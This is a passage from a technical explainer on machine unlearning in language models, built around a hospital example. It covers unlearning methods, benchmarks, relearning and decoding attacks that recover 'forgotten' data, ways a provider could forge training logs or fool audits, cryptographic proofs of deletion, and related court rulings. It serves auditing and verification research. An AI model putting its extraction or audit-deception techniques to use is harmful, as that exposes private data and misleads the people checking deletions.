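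The hospital could train one LoRA add-on per shard and keep all of a patient's letters in the same shard. With 27,000 patients and 20 shards, each deletion would require retraining one add-on on about 1,350 patients' letters. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes such a system. After each deletion, it falls back on add-ons trained on fewer slices, so its performance declines until it needs full retraining. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) warns that maintaining separate models for hundreds or thousands of clients or documents can require too many resources to be practical.

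According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee also assumes that people don't choose their deletion requests in response to the model. A patient who asks for deletion after seeing a leaked diagnosis breaks this assumption. The paper restores a guarantee for such requests by selecting the shards independently of one another.

### Changing the finished model

Approximate methods briefly fine-tune the existing model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and adjusts the weights to make a forget text z of n tokens less predictable:

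maximize −(1/n) × Σ log P(zᵢ | z₁…zᵢ₋₁)

The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so training to increase it can degrade the model until it produces gibberish. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows a model that only repeated the word "always". To prevent this, a common variant called gradient difference also continues ordinary training on the retain set. Another variant penalizes departures from the original model's probabilities on that set.

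Negative preference optimization, or NPO, weakens the push as it takes effect. If r is the probability of the forget text under the new model divided by its probability under the original one, and γ is a constant, NPO works as follows:

minimize (2/γ) × log(1 + r^γ)

The push on log r has strength 2r^γ/(1 + r^γ), which starts at 1. With γ = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the text is 1% as probable as before. In gradient ascent, the push on the log probability never weakens.

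Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the hidden states h at chosen layers. It pushes them toward a fixed random vector v on the forget set and keeps them close to the original model's on the retain set:

minimize average over forget set of ‖h_new − v‖² + α × average over retain set of ‖h_new − h_original‖²

Developers can also train the model to answer "I don't know", or leave its weights unchanged and add an instruction to the prompt. An auditor with the weights can undo the second approach by omitting the instruction.

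### What TOFU and MUSE score

TOFU, a widely used benchmark from 2024, contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn some. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them in pretraining. Training a counterfactual model without the forgotten authors also takes little compute. TOFU measures how closely the unlearned model's answer probabilities match the counterfactual model's, and how well the unlearned model still answers other questions.

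MUSE, also from 2024, uses Harry Potter books and news articles to test unlearning on six criteria. The first three are whether the model still recites the text, answers questions about it or reveals that it was in the training data. The other three are performance on the retained data, on larger forget sets and after repeated unlearning requests.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, conclude that unlearning benchmarks measure suppression well but cannot certify removal against someone trying to recover the information. Benchmarks can also overstate suppression. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes models that score as successful even though they only rephrase the answer they were supposed to forget.

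A removed fact may also follow from facts that remain. If a hospital makes a model unlearn a patient's diabetes diagnosis but leaves the insulin prescription, the diagnosis can still be inferred. In the family-relationship test of *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), making one fact impossible to deduce could require removing more than ten others. No method scored at least 0.8 on both removing the necessary facts and preserving the rest. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) also found that when the evaluation includes correlated facts, unlearning is often much less effective than reported.

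### The relearning test

Suppressed text can return after further training, as the fine-tuning experiments with books suggest. A relearning test uses this to look for hidden information. But if the further training includes the fact in question, its return proves little, because the model may simply have learned it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing others:

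1. Choose facts that do not help to predict one another, and divide them into five groups of 157.
2. Unlearn all five groups.
3. Retrain the model on four of them.
4. Ask about the fifth, which the retraining left out.

If unlearning only taught the model to withhold facts of this kind, retraining it on four of the five groups of facts may also make it stop withholding the fifth. But the other four groups contain nothing that could restore the fifth if unlearning erased it.

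Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. The facts, such as the years of historical events, came from pretraining. They measured:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5% of its original value. The scale is a little misleading because the questions were multiple choice. If the original model answers 60% of four-choice questions correctly, a model that had lost all the facts would still get 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean that the model regained about four fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing.

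The results differed for birth years of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A model that had never trained on these birth years got up to 31.2% right after the same retraining, so there was little sign that those two methods had left information hidden in the model. This case is closer to the hospital's, although the evidence comes from a single dataset. Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are relatively superficial and so easier to reverse.

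They also tried the test on a model in which the information was known to be hidden rather than removed. They taught it birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten years fell to 35%, although the layers trained on them were unchanged. Retraining on some of the forgotten years brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The test could still miss facts if a method hid each one in a different way, so a low recovery rate does not prove removal.

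### Recovering private details without retraining

Hu, Tian and colleagues showed in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (August 2026) that unlearned information can sometimes be recovered without retraining. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and nine-digit social insurance number, and wrote four differently worded questions about each detail. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B until it answered every question correctly. They then had the model unlearn one kind of detail at a time, for 20 people when the detail was a birth year or blood type and for 5 when it was a postcode or insurance number.

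The auditor has the weights and knows which unlearning method the developer used. The auditor gives the model a question and the start of the answer, such as "Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is", and restricts each following position to letters or digits according to the postcode format. For methods based on gradient ascent, the auditor picks the *least* probable character at each position, because unlearning has pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking, where they are as easy to find as at the top.

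The table shows what happened to one invented person's postcode, N5J2E7:

| Unlearning method | Direct answer | Most probable characters | Least probable characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 888888888… | X8X8X8 | G5J2E7 |
| Gradient difference | 0000000000… | A8A6P1 | N5J2E7 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for other changes | 7766667888… | J7B1B1 | N5J2E7 |
| Training to refuse | "I'm not familiar with that topic." | N5J2E3 | R3R9P3 |
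| NPO | J2M1N4 | J2M1N4 | N3N3P2 |

With the penalty, gradient ascent seemed to have erased the postcodes completely, but the auditor recovered nearly 97% of their characters, getting about one in 30 wrong. The test covered only five people, though the small sample is less of a concern because a random guess would match a whole postcode only once in 17.6 million attempts.

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on data that left out the forgotten details. Picking the least probable characters did not change this model's errors on postcodes and insurance numbers, and only slightly changed its errors on blood types and birth years. The information in the unlearned models therefore came from their training on the forgotten details. Gradient ascent had overcorrected, so it did not meet the definition of exact unlearning.

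Training the model to refuse had left the information almost intact. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error for birth years fell from 0.82 for direct answers to 0.03 for the most probable digits. Results on a second model, Qwen3-8B, were similar.

NPO held up better, since choosing the most probable characters hardly reduced its errors. When the researchers kept many probable postcodes instead of one, the best of them was closer to the true postcode than the best of equally many random guesses, so some trace seemed to remain. This is weaker evidence than the other results because they compared the search with random guessing, not with the retrained model.

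Gradient difference did well in Deeb and Roger's relearning test on fine-tuned birth years, but Hu and colleagues recovered much of what the method was supposed to have removed. The results don't contradict each other, because the two experiments used different models and settings, but they show why a hospital shouldn't rely on one kind of test. Hu and colleagues describe their recovery methods as simple and far from optimal, so a better attack might recover more.

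### Similar records left in the data

An unlearning request may also cover too little. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) fine-tuned small language models on questions and answers and their paraphrases. They then unlearned only the original version of a question and answer, using eight variants of gradient ascent, NPO and other methods, and measured how many words and phrases the model's answers shared with the correct ones.

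After unlearning, the models usually still answered the paraphrased questions better than before fine-tuning. Including paraphrases in the training data also made the original question harder to unlearn, and in almost all cases the model's answer to it stayed closer to the correct one. One method avoided the problem only by ruining the model's ability to answer such questions at all.

Xu and colleagues treat this as a failure of unlearning, and they make the same criticism of retraining from scratch, which they tested only on image models. They could still reconstruct images resembling the removed one if similar images stayed in the training data. But under Bourtoule and colleagues' definition, retraining without the target is correct by construction, and the model is allowed to learn anything it can from the other records. Without retrained language models for comparison, it is also unclear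 how much of the text knowledge that survived unlearning would have survived even if the unlearning had been perfect.

The practical problem is choosing the forget set. A patient who wants a diagnosis removed presumably wants the model to unlearn every letter that mentions it, including a referral filed elsewhere or a relative's family history. If the hospital unlearns one letter out of 14, even an exact method may leave the diagnosis in the model. Xu and colleagues found that adding noise during unlearning helps, but the hospital would still need to find the other letters.

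### Whether the test teaches the answer

A recovery test can also make unlearning look worse than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model's accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it had never trained on anything about them. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. An auditor running a relearning test on TOFU could mistake this improvement for the return of hidden knowledge.

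Prompts can carry answers too. One earlier attack searched automatically for a 100-token prompt that made an unlearned model answer about 55% of nearly 1,300 biology questions correctly. Specifying that many answers takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. This only shows that the prompt could hold the answers, so Feng and colleagues also trained a model on the test questions until it overfitted, then used it to find a prompt. When they gave that prompt to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

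The answer format also made a large difference. With the earlier attack's prompt, accuracy was 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when its training data had the same format as the unlearning data. Auditors who make different but reasonable choices could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

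Feng and colleagues recommend limiting and disclosing how much information a test could introduce, and reporting results in several formats. The most useful control is to run the same test on a model that never had the information. Deeb and Roger ran this control for birth years, and Hu and colleagues ran it with their retrained model. Deeb and Roger report no such control for the facts learned in pretraining, though they chose facts that should not help predict one another.

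Another solution is to retrain the model on so little data that it could hardly teach the answers. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set then raised accuracy to 62.4%. Five examples cannot contain hundreds of answers, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

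### Filtering before training and distilling afterward

A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by leaving the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on potentially dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. They flagged suspicious documents with a word list, and in one version of the filter a small classifier rechecked some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

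The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering withstood this much longer than safeguards added after training, which earlier attacks had typically undone within several hundred steps.

They also fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts hidden states as RMU does, but it did not improve the filtered models' answers. The Wikipedia text therefore had not taught the biology, and the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must have been there all along. This comparison answers Feng and colleagues' objection particularly well.

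The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and a developer who has already trained a model would have to retrain it from scratch to use filtering. Developers must also decide before training whether to use memorization sinks, which set neurons aside for repeated text.

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can be applied later. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first used it to show that a model can give the right outputs without having lost the knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their token probabilities almost matched. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when both models were trained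 on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the English-only model did.

A new model trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. In a more realistic test, the teachers were models unlearned by gradient difference, RMU or a third method. The new models that imitated them resisted relearning much better than the teachers did, and some resisted it almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

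Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

Here N is a set of random weights and β sets their scale. A larger α erases more of the old model, which slows relearning but means the repair takes more computation. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. It also slowed relearning on Gemma 2 2B, a more realistic model, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and performance. The researchers suspect that they distilled too briefly.

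They removed broad abilities such as Korean and multiplication, not single records. Hu and colleagues' results suggest a possible problem with records. If the teacher ranks a patient's postcode last, a student that imitates all its probabilities could learn that ranking too. The hospital would need to test the student the same way it tests the teacher.

### Which methods remove information

Shankar and colleagues found that none of the approximate methods they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. The evidence is nevertheless stronger for some approaches than for others:

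| Approach | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The weights stay the same | Suppression |
| Training to refuse | Restricting the output to valid characters recovers most details | Suppression |
| Gradient ascent and gradient difference | Relearning recovers pretrained facts, and the least probable characters reveal fine-tuned ones | Mostly suppression |
| RMU | Relearning recovers both pretrained and fine-tuned facts | Suppression |
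| NPO | Resists simple decoding, but weak traces seem to remain | Unresolved |
| Distillation into a new model | Relearning is sometimes almost as slow as in a model that never had the ability | Evidence of removal for broad abilities |
| Filtering, full retraining or SISA | The final weights never train on the forget set | Removal, if the forget set is complete |

The hospital can remove a patient's letters more easily than the developer of its base model can, because it only has to repeat the fine-tuning. It can delete the add-on and train a new one from the original model without those letters. This works only if the original model never trained on them. The hospital should also keep records of the new run, since the patient cannot see which letters went into it.

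## Whether a provider can prove that data were deleted

Suppose the hospital tells the patient that it has retrained its model without the letters. The patient can't watch the training run, and the hospital could save money by skipping it. If a controlled test still reveals the diagnosis, the patient knows that the deletion failed. If it doesn't, the hospital may have retrained the model, taught it to withhold the diagnosis or put a filter in front of it. To prove deletion, the hospital would need evidence that it could not produce without deleting the letters.

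### Why the weights prove nothing

A model's new weights do not prove that a record was deleted. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that training with a record and training without it can produce practically the same weights. This is possible because each training step depends on the average gradient of a batch of examples, and a batch without the record may have almost the same average as one with it.

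A verifier could also ask for a training log, which lists the weights before and after each step, the batch and the settings. The verifier repeats a step and accepts it if the result is close enough to the logged weights. Some tolerance is necessary because computers round differently. A dishonest provider can use that tolerance to forge the log:

1. Find every step whose batch contained the record.
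2. Draw many random batches from the rest of the data.
3. Compute where each of them would have moved the weights.
4. Enter the batch that comes closest in the log.

The model stays exactly as it was, and the log no longer mentions the record.

Large batches make forging easier because their average gradients differ less. The typical distance between a batch's average gradient and the average over all the data shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so it is ten times smaller for batches of 1,000 than for batches of 10. When Thudi and colleagues forged steps for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, using batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the logged ones by only about 10⁻⁶. They conclude that a provider can at best prove that it ran a suitable deletion procedure, so an auditor has to check the procedure.

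Forging may be harder in practice than this suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that a verifier can easily detect existing attacks, because the forged gradients are not close enough to the real ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, cite another result that exact forgery is infeasible under certain conditions. A verifier who can closely reproduce the provider's hardware can therefore set a strict tolerance. Fine-tuning batches are also often much smaller than 1,000, though Thudi and colleagues did not test language models.

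A forged log doesn't remove anything from the model's weights. The hospital would choose replacement batches to imitate the effect of the patient's letter, so an extraction test could still expose the diagnosis even if the log passed every check.

### Tests that use only the model's answers

The hospital might instead let an auditor query the model. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two deceptions involving image classifiers to test how much such queries can prove.

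For requests to remove a whole class of images, they retrained only the last layer, so that the model became unsure about that class. For requests to remove individual images, they left the model unchanged and added a lookup table. If someone submitted a listed image, the system returned the model's prediction for another image of the same class that the model had never trained on.

They then measured accuracy on the deleted images, ran the membership inference attack LiRA, and compared predictions before and after the supposed deletion. On average, the deception passed these tests in 97.0% of trials for classes and 97.7% for individual images.

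If the provider's answers look the same as those of an honestly retrained model, no test that uses only those answers can distinguish the two, however sophisticated the statistic. An auditor could get past the lookup table by submitting slightly altered images, since the table recognizes only the exact images on its list, but a provider could make the matching looser. A hospital could similarly use a filter that recognizes the patient's name and has the model write about an unknown patient instead.

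### Comparing hidden states before and after

Zhou and colleagues propose looking at the model's hidden states, which these deceptions leave unchanged. Their check works as follows:

1. Run the old and new models on the deleted items and on equally many items that the provider kept.
2. For each item, measure four changes between the models: which units are most active, the direction of the hidden state, which reference items are its nearest neighbors, and how closely it resembles reference items with the same label.
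3. For each measure, subtract the average change in the kept items from the average change in the deleted ones.
4. Shuffle the labels "deleted" and "kept" many times to see how large these differences get by chance.
5. Accept the deletion if at least two of the four differences are larger than chance would explain.

The comparison with kept items matters because any further training moves hidden states somewhat. The check accepted 98.9% of real class deletions and 94.9% of real image deletions. It rejected 99.5% and 99.8% of the deceptions. It also rejected at least 92.9% of models that had trained longer, unlearned the wrong images or trained further on the images they should have unlearned.

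In these accuracy figures, a deletion counts as genuine if the provider ran one of six unlearning procedures, four of which are approximate. The check can therefore show that the provider changed how the model processes the deleted items, but not that the information is gone. A provider that used RMU might well pass, although relearning tests recover much of the information that RMU hides.

Incomplete deletion can also pass the check. When the researchers unlearned only three quarters of the requested images, the check accepted the result 64.7% of the time, and 84.2% of the time for class requests.

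A request to delete one patient's letters would also be much smaller than those in the main experiments, which removed an entire class or 10% of the images. With a single letter and a single control, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so the difference could not be significant at the 5% level.

The auditor needs to run both models in software that exposes their hidden states, but doesn't need the weights, gradients or training logs. The auditor also needs the deleted data and some of the data the provider kept, in this case other patients' letters. Zhou and colleagues assume that the software reports the true hidden states, and they do not address whether the provider deploys the model it submitted. The hospital would also have to keep the old model, with whatever that model retains of the letters, until the audit is over.

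### How much an auditor has to measure

A test can also wrongly fail an honest provider. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) retrained 502 image models to see whether an auditor would notice that a particular image had been left out of training. They knew which images they had left out, so every miss was an error in the test.

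With false alarms limited to 5%, a membership test missed many of these deletions. For 7.8% of the images, it detected the deletion only when the researchers gave it more dimensions of the hidden state than the 36 that the model's last layer uses. The test detected the deletion of one cocker spaniel photo at 256 dimensions, with false alarms on 4% of the control models. False alarms rose to 8% with all 512 dimensions, so using more dimensions doesn't always help. The test missed the deletion of a bulldog photo at every setting.

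The same study proves a lower limit on what an auditor must measure to serve many people with one test. Suppose the auditor summarizes the difference between the old and new models in d numbers. For each of n patients, the auditor computes a linear score, a weighted sum of those numbers. A patient's score should be high if the hospital deleted that patient's record and close to zero if it deleted someone else's. Let r be the highest tolerated ratio of the off-target response to the on-target response. Then:

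d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)r²)

To see why, arrange the scores in an n by n table, with a row for each deletion and a column for each patient. Scale each column so that the entry for the patient's own deletion is 1. All other entries are then at most r in size. The table's rank, the number of independent patterns in it, cannot exceed d, because every score comes from the same d numbers. For any square table, the squared sum of the diagonal is at most the rank times the sum of all squared entries, so:

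n² ≤ d × (n + n(n − 1)r²)

Dividing both sides by the bracket gives the limit.

For 10,000 records and r = 0.1, the auditor needs at least 100 dimensions (10,000/100.99 ≈ 99.02, rounded up). At r = 0.01, the auditor needs at least 5,001, which is more than the 4,096 numbers in one hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B, though an auditor could combine hidden states from several prompts. If the test must not respond to other deletions at all, the auditor needs 10,000.

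The limit applies only to linear scores, and a more complicated score might need fewer dimensions. Having enough dimensions doesn't guarantee that a test works. The limit is for tests that must work for every patient, so it doesn't constrain a test designed for a single known record.

Whether a test can detect a deletion also depends on what it counts. Luo and colleagues trained small models to generate pairs of colors and shapes, leaving out one of 256 pairs each time. Counting colors and shapes separately could not reliably identify any missing pair, since leaving out the red triangle makes red rarer just as leaving out the red circle does. Counting complete pairs in the same outputs identified all 256. Similarly, counting how often the hospital's model mentions diabetes would not reveal whose letters the hospital had removed.

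When a patient has several letters, a score may respond strongly even if the hospital has deleted only some of them. In a version with 16 records, the researchers calculated the best possible linear score for each pair of records. When they compared deleting the pair with deleting two unrelated records, the strongest false response was 14% of the true one. This rose to 43% when they also included deletions of just one of the two requested records. An auditor who calibrates a test only on unrelated deletions could therefore certify a hospital that removed one letter and kept the other.

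### Training a model to pass the audit

In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose that the provider create the evidence itself. They call a deletion auditable if the new model finds the deleted texts much less probable than the old model did, while the kept texts stay about as probable as before. For a text y of n tokens written in reply to a prompt x, the gap is:

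G = (1/n) × Σ [log P_old(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log P_new(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Auditability measures how well G separates deleted texts from kept ones, expressed as an AUC. Some unlearning methods score poorly, so the researchers add a training stage called GapWiden. It trains the new model on the deleted texts until their average gap reaches 6, and holds the gap near zero for the kept texts. A gap of 6 makes each token about 400 times less probable on average. On the largest forget set of the TOFU benchmark, GapWiden raised the auditability of two weak methods from 0.62 and 0.80 to 1.00.

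The weakness is that the provider trains the model on the same statistic it offers as proof. A score of 1.00 after GapWiden shows that this training worked, but not that the model has lost the diagnosis, which might still appear in a paraphrase or after relearning. Even without GapWiden, the score can be high when the model has forgotten little. On TOFU's smallest forget set, plain gradient ascent had an auditability of 0.98 but scored only 0.275 out of 1 for forgetting.

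The target of 6 is also the same for every text, regardless of the gap that honest retraining would produce. A target that is too large causes the kind of overcorrection that let Hu and colleagues recover postcodes. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights of either model could in theory use the gap to extract the deleted data, and they warn against using their method on open-weight models.

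Widening the gap also makes it easier for outsiders to work out which texts the provider deleted. For one method, an attacker's AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.76. The researchers therefore add a sampler, GapVeil, to hide the gap from users:

1. The original model, from before unlearning, drafts a reply.
2. The software computes G for the draft and sends the reply if G is below a threshold.
3. If G is too high, the software bans the content words of the rejected draft, and the original model tries again.

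Every word that users see therefore comes from the model trained on the deleted data, and the unlearned model serves only as a detector. If the hospital used this system, it would have to keep the old weights, and anyone who obtained them could extract the patient's letters as before. The system would filter what users see, but by the definition of exact unlearning, the hospital would not have unlearned anything.

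The filter may work well on a benchmark and still miss a diagnosis, because G is an average over the whole reply. If two tokens in a 200-token letter reveal the diagnosis and each has a gap of 6, while the other tokens have no gap, G is only 0.06. The filter can also block too much. On news articles from the MUSE benchmark, the average score on kept data fell from 0.57 to 0.38, which the researchers attribute to names and phrases that the deleted and kept articles share. Hospital letters also share names and phrases.

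Nor does the patient get to compute the score. It requires both models, and the provider holds them.

### Signed logs and cryptographic proofs

Evidence about the procedure has to start with a record that the hospital cannot change unnoticed. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file, which the hospital can publish without revealing the contents. If the hospital publishes commitments to its letters, code and weights during training, and signs each entry in its log, it cannot later substitute other files unnoticed. A signature shows who issued the log and that nobody has changed it since, but the hospital could still have signed false entries.

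Detailed logs also take a lot of storage to keep and a lot of computation to check. The weights of a 9-billion-parameter model take up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. One pass through the 378,035 notes in Ronaghi and colleagues' archive, in batches of 64, has about 5,900 steps, so saving the weights after each step would take about 106 terabytes. Saving a LoRA add-on would take far less. Repeating every step takes as much computation as the training itself. If the auditor repeats only 100 random steps, the chance of including at least one of the 14 steps that used a typical patient's notes is about 21%.

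A zero-knowledge proof avoids repeating the training. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the hospital could prove that it retrained correctly while keeping its letters and weights secret. In the system by Wang and colleagues, the provider commits to the full dataset once and gives each record i a secret bit bᵢ, which is 1 for records to use and 0 for records to leave out. If gᵢ is the record's gradient, each training step uses:

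g = Σ bᵢgᵢ / Σ bᵢ

The provider retrains with the deleted record's bit set to 0 and proves that every step followed this rule. Because the committed dataset stays the same, the provider can't add new records during retraining.

The system selects batches with a random function whose output anyone can verify, because a provider could otherwise prove each step correctly and still choose convenient batches. With 1,024 records and batches of 10, a provider choosing freely has about 3 × 10²³ possible batches for each step. The random function leaves 103 possible batches in each pass through the data.

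Wang and colleagues report that proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds on an ordinary computer, and verifying the 192-byte proof took 0.2 seconds. But the network had only four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, or about 40 parameters, and proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps. If it also grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one step for a 9-billion-parameter model would take nearly seven years on the same computer. This is a crude estimate, since better hardware and other proof systems would shorten the time, while long texts would lengthen it. Training only a LoRA add-on would still leave most of the work, because the proof would have to cover the computation through the full model.

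Secure hardware is a cheaper alternative. A protected chip runs the training and signs a statement about which program it ran on which data. Each approach leaves something for the patient to take on trust:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the patient has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log | The hospital issued this account, and nobody has changed it since | The account itself, unless an auditor repeats the steps with a strict tolerance |
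| Statement from secure hardware | A certain program ran on certain data | The chip's manufacturer and its protection against tampering |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights result from training without the marked records | The cryptography, and for some systems the people who generated its initial secret values |

None of them shows that the hospital marked all of the patient's letters, that the starting model had never been trained on them, or that doctors now use the new model. The hospital could also have kept a copy of the old model.

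Similar records that stay in the data are a problem here too. Wang and colleagues have the provider prove how close each remaining record's gradient is to the deleted record's, which flags near-copies. They leave open what to do with flagged records, because a flagged record may belong to someone else who wants it used, and people could abuse deletion requests to remove other people's data.

For a fine-tuned model, an independent auditor could do the retraining. The hospital would hand over the base model, the code and the remaining letters, and the auditor would train a new add-on and check that the hospital installs it. This takes one fine-tuning run, and the hospital would have no batches to forge. Thudi and colleagues similarly suggest that a regulator whom users trust could take on the work of verification. However, the auditor would have to handle every other patient's letters to reassure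 the one patient whose letters were deleted.

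## What courts and data-protection authorities accept as evidence

A court or data-protection authority may have to decide whether a model's weights contain a text in a legal sense, for example when an author sues over a novel they believe the model contains or a patient complains that they doubt a deletion. Courts in Munich and London gave opposite answers within a week of each other, partly because they saw different evidence.

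Copyright owners control who may copy a work. If a model's weights are a copy, storing or distributing the model may infringe even if no user obtains the text. If they are not, the owner has to object to the copying during training or to the model's outputs.

### Munich: song lyrics in the weights

GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the songs included "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken", and that GEMA argued GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, the evidence was that the model repeatedly answered simple prompts with identical or nearly identical lyrics. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, as Mondaq's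 *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* notes, so GEMA didn't need a membership test.

On November 11, 2025, Munich Regional Court I ruled that the models contained copies of the lyrics. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the court's finding that the lyrics are "reproducibly fixed in the models" and its view that the details of how memorization works "can remain open". The court inferred that the models contained the lyrics because they had trained on them and could reproduce them, and the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence.

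An auditor would have asked for a control, such as songs released after training. The lack of one matters little for long passages, because Cooper and colleagues' tests on new books showed that a model is very unlikely to reproduce even 50 tokens of a text it has not memorized. Lyrics rhyme and repeat, so they are easier to predict than prose, but hardly by enough to explain a whole verse. A control would matter more for a short refrain.

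Lawyers have criticized how the court established the facts. The law firm Freshfields objects that it inferred storage without calling technical experts. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the court relied on selected screenshots and on prompts that only looked simple. A screenshot doesn't show how many attempts preceded it or what else was in the model's context. The number of attempts affects how easily a user could get the lyrics, but a long exact match is strong evidence of memorization even if it took a thousand tries. Lyrics hidden in the context would be a more serious problem, because the model could have copied them.

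The ruling also affects when developers may train models. EU law lets them copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner opts out. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court applied this exception to the preparation of training data but not to the training itself. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment more narrowly, as allowing training that does not lead to memorization. On that reading, a developer must test the finished model to know whether its training was lawful.

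According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Training the model to refuse requests for lyrics would probably not satisfy the order to stop storing them, since the weights would still contain the lyrics. The case is on appeal at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

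The same Munich court extended its reasoning to music on July 31, 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. Conventus Law reports that the case concerned six compositions, that one matching output for each was enough, and that the court declined to commission an expert opinion. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court did consider academic research on extraction, and that it compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work inexactly. The comparison holds only for songs that someone already knows how to prompt for, because a model has no standard decoder as a JPEG does.

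### London: photographs and an image generator

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main copyright claims about the model's training and the images it produced. It dropped the training claims because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It kept the claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

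The High Court rejected this claim on November 4, 2025. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* quotes its finding that Stable Diffusion did not "store or reproduce" Getty's images. Training on the photographs had changed the weights, but the court considered the result a set of learned patterns. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains that the court did find limited trademark infringement, because some generated images contained Getty's watermark. The watermark shows that the model had learned something specific from Getty's collection. But the same mark appears on a huge number of photographs, so reproducing it is almost no evidence that the model retains any particular one.

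The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich court had nine texts and model outputs that matched them. The claim about outputs was no longer before the London court, so it did not need to decide whether anyone could recover a particular photograph from the model. The two countries also define reproduction differently (Mondaq).

There is still disagreement, though, over whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work. Norton Rose Fulbright considers the description of weights as statistical parameters decisive in the London case. But the weights of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B are also statistical parameters, and Llama can reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book. A court that applied the London reasoning literally would have to find that Llama contains no copy of that book. Getty's appeal may clarify this. Mondaq's *House of Lords Committee endorses licensing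 first approach to AI and copyright*, written before a government report due in March 2026, describes the appeal as pending.

### Text the model looked up
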